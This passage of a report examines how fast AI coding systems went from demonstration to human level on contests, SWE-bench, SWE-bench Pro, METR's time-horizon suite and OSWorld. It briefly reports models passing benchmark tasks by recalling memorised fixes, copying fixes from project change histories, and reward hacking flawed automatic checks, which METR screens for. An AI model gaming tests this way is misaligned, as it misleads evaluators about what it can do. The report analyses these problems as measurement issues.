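If systems that relied on mass sampling and hand-built selection are excluded, the first of the remaining systems to reach the top 15% was o1, whose score OpenAI announced in September 2024, two years and seven months after AlphaCode. Progress was faster when measured from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that could solve a few contest problems unaided. OpenAI reported a model at the 99.8th percentile within nine months of GPT-4o and beat every ICPC team within 16 months, so a two-year forecast based on GPT-4o's rating would have been too cautious.

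### Forecasts for the hardest problems

Ranks in large contests reveal little about performance on the hardest problems, because hardly any entrants solve them. LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark built from contest problems, scores easy, medium and hard problems separately. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports results on this benchmark for an open model with a Codeforces rating at the 99.6th percentile. The model solved 88% of the easy problems from early 2025, but only 0.7% of the hard ones and none of the next quarter's hard problems.

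Forecasters expected slow progress on this hard tier. The median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel reportedly predicted a best score of 14% for 2026, while GPT-5.2, which was already in use in December 2025, reportedly scored 33% on one set of the problems. If both figures are right, a model had passed the forecast before the year began, although a score on one set may not match the measure the panel had in mind. The panel was far from unanimous. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, predicted at least 60% by 2030.

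More recent scores on the benchmark as a whole are much higher. Ficek and colleagues measured 83.8% for GLM 5.2, an open model, and 78.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures combine all difficulties, so we can't tell from them how either model does on the hard tier. The AtCoder final is better evidence of what the best systems can do. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said two of its five problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen before, and OpenAI's system solved both, one of them after about three hours. He added that six months earlier it could not have solved most of the five.

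### Contest skill and software maintenance

Models that did better in contests also did better on more ordinary programming. OpenAI tested its models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 tasks that involve building features and applications across several files. o1 solved 63.9%, about 13 points more than GPT-4o. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bugs, o3 beat o1 by 22.8 points. But the gain on Astra looks modest beside the one on Codeforces, where GPT-4o was in the 11th percentile and o1 in the 89th, though pass rates and percentiles can only be compared roughly.

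The nature of contest problems explains much of the difference. Like a HumanEval problem, a contest problem comes with a precise statement and no existing code to understand. Przemysław Dębiak, who won AtCoder's 2025 final for approximate solutions, said the algorithm problems at its finals take a lot of thought but are relatively easy to implement. In software maintenance, the change itself is often simple, but it is hard to work out what the user wants and which other parts of the program depend on the code.

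Training on contests does not teach a model to write code that other people can work with. In Nvidia's version, a program that passes every test earns the full reward even if nobody else could read it. Unreadable code does not hurt a competitor, because nobody has to change the program after the contest ends.

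## Fixing reported bugs in real code: SWE-bench

To test models on software maintenance, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built a benchmark from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub.

### How a bug report becomes a task

GitHub users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. From these, they kept only those where at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it, which left 2,294 tasks.

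The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix. It has to write a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. An automatic check applies the patch and runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to see whether the problem is gone. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to see whether the patch broke anything else. The patch must pass every test, and the model sees none of them. On average, the codebase has 438,000 lines and the human fix changes 33.

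One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from comments in code. A user reported that Sphinx formatted lists headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The user pointed to the suspected code and gave examples that reproduced the error. The accepted fix made Sphinx check the setting and, if it was on, format these lists like ordinary parameters. SWE-Llama, an open model the researchers had trained for such tasks, received the right file and edited the right function, but its code behaved as if the setting were always on. One of the tests generates documentation with the setting off, so the patch failed.

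### From 2% to near saturation

The best model in October 2023 was Anthropic's Claude 2, which resolved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45 of them. It saw only the files that a keyword search chose, and it wrote a single patch without running anything. At the setting that gave the best score, the search found at least one of the right files in only 35% of tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it resolved 4.8%.

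The next well-known score comes from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of the original benchmark. Many of the original tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague or correct fixes failed the tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each, and the company dropped any task in which even one of them saw a serious flaw. That removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks, and the 500 were chosen from the remainder.

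Later scores come from the SWE-bench website, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and the Gradient Institute review that opened the discussion of the two-year pattern.

| Date | System | Task set | Resolved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 with keyword search | Original | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | Original | 16% | OpenAI |
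| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | Verified | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 65% | SWE-bench |
| Late 2025 | Best reported | Verified | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| Mid-2026 | Best reported | Verified | roughly 95% | Gradient Institute |

If Claude 2 marks the party-trick stage, models took just over two years to reach 80%. If GPT-4o marks it instead, they took about 15 months to reach 80% and just under two years to reach 95%. The first and last rows of the table don't measure the same thing, so these times are weaker support for the two-year pattern than they appear.

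GPT-4o, run with the same software, scored twice as high on the new task set as on the original. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase is not only because the new set has easier tasks. Removing impossible tasks made the measurement more accurate, but it also made the climb from 2% to 33% in ten months about twice as steep as it would have been on the original tasks.

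Agent software made an even larger difference. It lets a model search a codebase, open and edit files, and run the tests it can see, instead of relying on one keyword search. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% with early retrieval software to 28.3% with a better system. The gain from a newer model without agent software was much smaller. Using the same keyword search, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the original tasks and Claude 3 Opus resolved 3.79%.

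Counting these gains is fair, since a programmer uses the model and its software together. But they are harder to extrapolate, because a model can go from having no tools to having tools only once. By 2025 the effect was smaller but still noticeable. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that custom software raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that its own upgrade in February 2026 improved scores significantly. It also notes that AI companies ran different numbers of tasks, such as 477 for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though leaving out a few tasks probably changed scores very little.

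Sources disagree about how quickly scores have risen recently. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, published in April 2026, describes a rise from 60% to "near 100%" in one year. Unless scores jumped between February and April, "near 100%" overstates a best score of about 81%.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

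Because progress had slowed, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails before the tests run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't describe. One such task comes from a pull request that fixed three separate bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The tests cover all three, but the model is given the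 description of only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. Broken tests can cause such failures, so they should be much more common among these tasks than among the other 362. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or at least 16% of the 500. OpenAI did not audit the rest and would have missed most tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those.

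Even 16% is more than the 5% to 10% of Verified that Brand and Denain had earlier estimated was invalid. They had inspected 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and rejected 14 of them. OpenAI's reviewers may have applied a stricter standard, or the additional reviewers may have caught more problems. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. A score of 80.9% would then be nearly perfect, and the measured time to human level should end in late 2025. The later rise to 95% would have little to do with fixing bugs, because a system needs to solve 475 tasks to score 95%, and at least 57 of those must be faulty.

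Some models passed such tasks by remembering the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added this option around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per task, looking for details they could only have memorised. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 could all reproduce the human fixes for some tasks, sometimes word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini recited details of the issue and the fix. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can correct the scores for contamination.

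Contamination mattered less at the start. Jimenez and colleagues found that Claude 2, when given the right files, resolved 4.9% of tasks from before 2023 and 4.2% of later ones. Faulty tests lower the final scores and so make the transit time look longer than it was, while contamination makes it look shorter. These errors partly offset each other, but no one has measured contamination well enough to say which is larger.

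### SWE-bench Pro and its eight-month climb

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder successor, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. It excludes small edits, so the average human fix changes 107 lines in 4.1 files. To prevent unfair failures, people rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements and, where necessary, gave the names that the tests use.

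They also tried to limit contamination. The public set of 731 tasks uses code under licences that discourage companies from training on it. A second set of 858 tasks stays private, and a third has 276 tasks from start-ups' private code.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public set in eight months. On Verified, the climb from 33% to 81% had taken about 15 months. At face value, these figures suggest that models improved faster on the public set's harder tasks.

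The low starting score of 23% is doubtful, however. Deng and colleagues report 41.8% for GPT-5 and 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same public tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out before the benchmark, scored 42.7%. They also describe separate runs that stopped after 50 steps or $2 of computing. Limits like these, or other differences in setup, probably explain much of the gap between 23% and 43%. If the starting score is 43.6%, the rise is 37 points rather than 57.

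Models also had a head start on Pro, because developers had already been building agent software for its format for two years. Jimenez and colleagues had released 19,000 similar issues and fixes as training material with the original benchmark, and Deng and colleagues cite work showing that such tasks are useful for reinforcement learning. The eight months of progress on Pro therefore continued what began on the original benchmark, with larger tasks, rather than showing a new skill going from demonstration to human level. Pro should not count as a separate case for the two-year pattern or a faster one.

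The final score has problems too. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in two ways. In the first, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, AI agents examined those, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) were broken. In the second, a separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

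If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them. That score means 587 solved tasks, which is 56 more than the agents considered sound and 105 more than the engineers did. Some of the excess comes from tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, but the agents found this fault in only about 30 tasks, and the engineers named it as the main fault in about 69. Models must therefore also have passed tasks whose instructions or tests were unfair, by guessing what the tests required, working it out from the surrounding code or having seen the answer.

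The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' change histories.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported these faults before OpenAI did. It appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark and describes an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common problem was lenient tests. For example, one task asks for a way to register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. Another task's tests fail correct programs because they require "is not one of" to do the same as "is one of", which was a bug in the project's original code.

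The evidence for a head start and measurement error is stronger than the evidence for faster progress. Progress may still have sped up somewhat, because even the smaller rise of 37 points took only about eight months. Measuring any speedup would require a sound set of tasks and the same agent software at the start and end of the period.

### Results on unfamiliar code

Tests on private or newly written tasks measure how well models perform without memorised answers. In 2025, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro but 15.7% on private tasks from start-ups, where the best score was 17.8%. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of company codebases, but familiarity with the public code could also explain it.

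By 2026 models could do well on at least some private code. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 changes that the data company's engineers had made to its own software, most of them in a codebase of 43 million lines. The best system, running Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts. The code is not public, so memorised fixes are unlikely to explain the result. However, Snowflake was testing its own coding product, and most SWE-bench scores allow only one attempt.

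Two other tests from 2026 give lower scores. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the best system scored 38.8% on private company code, but the test has only ten tasks. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), engineers wrote 100 new tasks for open-source projects, and the median solution changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with partial credit for incomplete work. Pigott picked the final tasks because they were hard for current models, so these scores understate how the models would do on a random sample of changes.

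These results show that memorisation does not explain the whole rise in SWE-bench scores, and that a 95% score on Verified is a poor predictor of success on larger changes.

### Why passing the tests is not a human level

No group of people has taken SWE-bench under the same conditions as the models. The human fixes pass every test because Jimenez and colleagues kept only tasks where they did. The developers who wrote those fixes could also discuss the problem with maintainers, and the tests came with their fixes. Their 100% is therefore not a fair human score to compare with the models' scores.

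An outside engineer who had only the issue to work from would do worse. One of the original tasks, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, concerns an option that the program ignores. To pass, a fix must print a warning in the exact wording that the maintainers agreed on in a discussion not shown to the model. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to score below 100% even on Verified, but did not measure how far below. If the true figure is 75%, the best models passed it in 2025. AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over* (2026) nevertheless describes the latest scores as nearly 100% "of the human baseline", although Stanford HAI's summary gives only a percentage.

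The tests also don't measure everything a good engineer does. Jimenez and colleagues warned in 2023 that even when model-written code worked, it was often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code. METR later asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that had passed the tests.

Most of the bugs are small. According to Brand and Denain, OpenAI's reviewers thought an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half the tasks come from Django. Even a human level measured on this set would apply only to short, clearly described repairs to a few well-known Python projects.

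The reviewers' times are estimates, and the few existing measurements suggest they are too low. METR had engineers fix six of the bugs. The reviewers had estimated that four of these would take less than 15 minutes each, but the engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain caution that six tasks are too few for firm conclusions, and that nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the code.

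## Many software tasks on one scale: METR's time horizon

METR has timed people on a wide range of software tasks besides the six SWE-bench bugs, and it uses the results to measure AI progress. Its time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. This puts three-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale, so one chart can compare a model from 2019 with one from 2026. A single benchmark can't, because its tasks would be impossible for the older model or trivial for the newer one.

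The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of measurements, notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, and 97 come from HCAST, a varied collection that ranges from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Some examples:

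| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Work out from examples how to convert one data format to another, and write the program | 56 minutes |
| Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30 | 8 hours |

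METR measures a model's horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and an automatic check scores the results. If a task has a graded score, METR converts it to a pass or a fail, with the pass mark set at human performance.
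3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability and equals 50% when x is zero, so a model has a 50% chance on tasks exactly as long as its horizon.

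METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. A curve through these two points has a β of about 0.56. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 86% of 15-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

These percentages describe groups of tasks, so a 50% success rate at a given length does not mean that a model has a 50% chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

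### Seven months, 89 days or 3.6 months

The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, in April 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon over this period and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. But o3 was well above the line, which suggested that progress had sped up.

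In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The result depends heavily on the first year included:

| Models included | Original tasks | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 figure for the enlarged suite reuses old estimates for the earliest models, so it is not an independent confirmation. The fall from 109 to 89 days comes mainly from changing the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It gives no interval for the 89 days. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January figures are not final.

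METR changed the tasks again on 20 November 2026, in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks should take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and deserve less weight than METR's own tables. The 3.6 months, about 110 days, is longer than January's 89 days, but the two figures come from different tasks, so the difference is not evidence of a slowdown.

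Even so, the faster pace changes forecasts considerably. The original paper extended the seven-month trend and forecast a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach the one-month horizon in 2027. A horizon of one 40-hour week is about two doublings shorter.

The speed-up may not apply to every kind of software work. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. It found no similar acceleration on another test that has not been a focus of such training, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

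### How long from 20% to 80%?

METR does not publish transit times, so this report calculates one from METR's curve. For tasks of a fixed length t, the calculation treats 20% success as the party-trick stage and 80% success as human level. The ratio r is a model's 50% horizon divided by its 80% horizon.

By definition, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks r times shorter than its 50% horizon. It therefore reaches 80% on tasks of length t when its horizon is r × t. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the model reaches 20% on the same tasks when its horizon is t/r. Between these two points the horizon grows by a factor of r², which takes 2·log₂(r) doublings. If each doubling takes a time D,

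transit time = 2 · D · log₂(r)

METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so r is about 10.7. With that ratio, models complete 20% of one-hour tasks when their 50% horizon is just under six minutes and 80% when it is nearly 11 hours, which is 6.8 doublings later. GPT-5's ratio is 5.5, and earlier models had ratios of 4 to 6 in the original paper.

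| Ratio r | Doublings needed | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each | At 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 28 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 5.5 (GPT-5) | 4.9 | 34 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| 6 | 5.2 | 36 months | 19 months | 15 months |
| 10.7 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 6.8 | 48 months | 25 months | 20 months |

The formula does not include task length, so longer tasks take just as long to go from the party-trick stage to human level, though they reach both stages later. The two-year claim requires this pattern. A task eight times as long as another reaches each stage three doublings later, which is 21 months at the old pace and about 11 at the pace reported in November.

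But the transit takes two years only for certain combinations of doubling time and ratio. At seven months per doubling, every ratio in the table gives more than two years. At 3.6 months, only the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 gives about two years, and the others give less. If the doubling time halves and the curve keeps its slope, the transit time halves too. It can stay at two years only if the curve flattens, which means a wider gap between the length of tasks models complete half the time and the length they complete reliably. If the doubling time fell from 7 to 3.6 months, r would have to rise from about 3.3 to about 10 to keep the transit at two years.

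The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are weak evidence of such a change. METR's 95% interval for its 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the ratio is also very uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and tested how well different curves predicted held-out results. Giving every model the same slope did better than METR's separate slopes on all but one of 12 measures. That supports the assumption of a constant β and suggests that much of the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 is noise. If both models had the same ratio, somewhere between their two estimates, the transit time would be 18 to 25 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

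The formula also assumes that tasks of equal length are about equally hard. A real benchmark mixes short tasks with long ones, and its average score climbs more slowly because the short tasks reach 80% first. The success rate on an individual task may rise faster than the formula predicts, since a model can switch from always failing a task to always passing it.

HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified provide a rough check on the formula. Scores on HumanEval rose from 28.8% to 91% in 34 months, equivalent to 29 months for a rise from 20% to 80% on the same curve. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% to 80.9% in about 15 months, or 19 months on the same basis. The HumanEval figure is close to what the formula gives at seven months per doubling, and the SWE-bench figure fits the faster pace of later years. However, flawed tests and contamination affected both benchmarks, and two cases would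 fit many other formulas.

### Are the doublings equal?

The calculation treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. A small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. On this view, the claim that AI is improving exponentially depends on the choice of scale.

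Nguyen and Fithian found a case of this in METR's data. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They let the relationship bend, with the same shape for every model, and this predicted held-out results better. The fitted shape was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is not much harder for AI than a 3-minute one. They conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

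Leading models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes in the January 2026 table, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 60 minutes. Some of the acceleration that METR measured from 2023 or 2024 may therefore be due to the scale. The scale is unlikely to explain all of it because, if Faisal's figure is right, horizons kept doubling about every 3.6 months long after models had left that range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

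The flat stretch makes the number of doublings between 20% and 80% vary along the scale, which affects the transit time. The formula is least reliable for tasks that take people between a few minutes and half an hour, which include many of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

### Whose time sets the scale?

Other criticisms concern the people METR timed. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the results rest on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. The people timed were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

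*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours, but Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number at only about four per task. For 29% of the tasks in the larger suite, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose everyone METR hired took twice as long as a typical programmer would. Every task would then look twice as long as it should, and so would every horizon. The doubling time would stay the same, because the ratio between any two horizons would not change. So would the transit time, since r is also a ratio.

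ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by rerunning METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The author is pseudonymous and had AI write nearly all the code, but the code is public, so others can check it.

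The 10% covers only errors in human completion times. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 changed by about 20%, so doubling times are more stable than horizons but still depend on which tasks METR includes.

Errors that grow or shrink with the length of the task are more serious, because they stretch or compress the scale. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, using the reviewers' guesses as task lengths, it got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on its own tasks. METR suggests that the reviewers may have underestimated the time needed for easier bugs by more than for harder ones, which would make the range of lengths look wider and progress look faster.

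METR's own suite might have the opposite problem. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

The people METR timed were also new to the code, so "human level" here means the level of a capable newcomer. On a small set of issues from METR's own projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. At that ratio, a two-hour horizon covers work that someone who knows the project would finish in 7 to 24 minutes.

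### The 50% bar

A tool that fails half the time is not reliable enough to leave unsupervised, and Witkin points out that horizons at 80% success are much shorter. In the original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 for the 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success therefore delays when models can do a given task reliably, but hardly changes the growth rate.

Some uses need a success rate above 80%. If GPT-5's curve held at higher success rates, its horizon at 99% would be about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

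An 80% success rate is a demanding standard for the longer tasks in the original suite, on which skilled people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%). If human level means matching that 51%, a model reaches it at about its 50% horizon, and going from 20% to human level takes half as long as the table suggests. With the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would be about a year. The comparison is rough because the people and the models attempted the tasks in different proportions.

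### Tidy tasks

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check. Witkin argues that this makes them so unrealistic that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: for example, none involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes.

To test whether tidiness affects the result, METR scored its longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but success rates rose at a similar pace in both groups, with no plateau in the messier one. If this holds more widely, models are worse at messy work but improving at it about as fast, and going from demonstration to human level should take about as long as it does for tidy work.

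Even the messier tasks had an automatic check, so the test covers only a limited range of messiness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* does not rule out much slower progress on the full range of software engineers' work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with very different horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by contrast, argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter and growing more slowly, and in METR's November update models fell short on tasks that need judgement.

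Comparing the failures of older and newer models suggests what has improved. METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1 model. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though o1's failures were on harder tasks. Models still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information, and both are common in real projects.

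### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. If the model completes nearly all of them, a wide range of horizons fits the results almost equally well. By January 2026, METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them. On the enlarged suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

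In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The longer tasks in the November update raise that limit, but timing humans gets harder as tasks get longer. Having four engineers each attempt a task that takes one working month would require about 670 hours of work, more than a quarter of the total for the original suite.

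A model can sometimes pass a task without doing the work by exploiting a flaw in the automatic check, which researchers call reward hacking. Because there are only 31 long tasks, a few disputed passes can move the top of the curve a long way. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores. In January, METR also removed or rewrote some tasks because they were confusing, had faulty scoring or were easy to cheat on.

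### A forecast that aged in weeks

On 14 January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, published a forecast of the time horizon at the end of the year. The longest measured at that point was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. As she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up, and her 20th and 80th percentiles at around 15 and 40 hours.

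Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching that horizon took more than half of the doublings in Cotra's median forecast for the whole year. She did not take the estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had, at least some of the time, solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

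Her starting point was sound, and most of the error came from her choice of which years' trend to extend. Starting from 289 minutes, thirteen months of growth gives a time horizon of about 17 hours if it doubles every seven months, and about 60 hours if it doubles every 109 days, the rate since 2024 on METR's original tasks. Her median was much closer to the slower trend. Faisal reports a time horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, for November. That lies between the two projections and matches her 80th percentile, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

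## Operating a computer through its screen: OSWorld

Some software work, such as testing a website, changing a program's settings or copying figures into a spreadsheet, involves little or no code. People do it mostly through windows, menus and buttons. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for AI systems that work this way, so its scores can show whether the two-year pattern extends beyond writing code. Unlike HumanEval and SWE-bench, OSWorld came with a measured human score.

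### Screenshots in, clicks out

OSWorld's 369 tasks run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset before each attempt. The machine has everyday programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. In 101 tasks, the model has to use more than one program. Thirty tasks are impossible because they ask for a feature that does not exist, and a model passes them by saying they can't be done.

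In one task, the model has to make the background layer of a picture green in GIMP without changing the object in front. The model gets a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a click, then gets a new screenshot, until it signals that it has finished. A script then checks the final state of the computer, for example a saved file. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark gives the GIMP task, which takes six clicks or keyboard entries, as an example of typical length.

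The best model in April 2024 was GPT-4, which completed 12.2% of the tasks. It worked from a text list of the buttons, menus and other elements on the screen, without seeing the screen itself. Models that worked from screenshots alone, as a person does, scored at most 5.8%. They often clicked in the wrong place, repeated themselves or got stuck when an unexpected window appeared. The human testers completed 72.4% of the tasks, taking a median of just under two minutes per task.

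### Which system passed the human score first?

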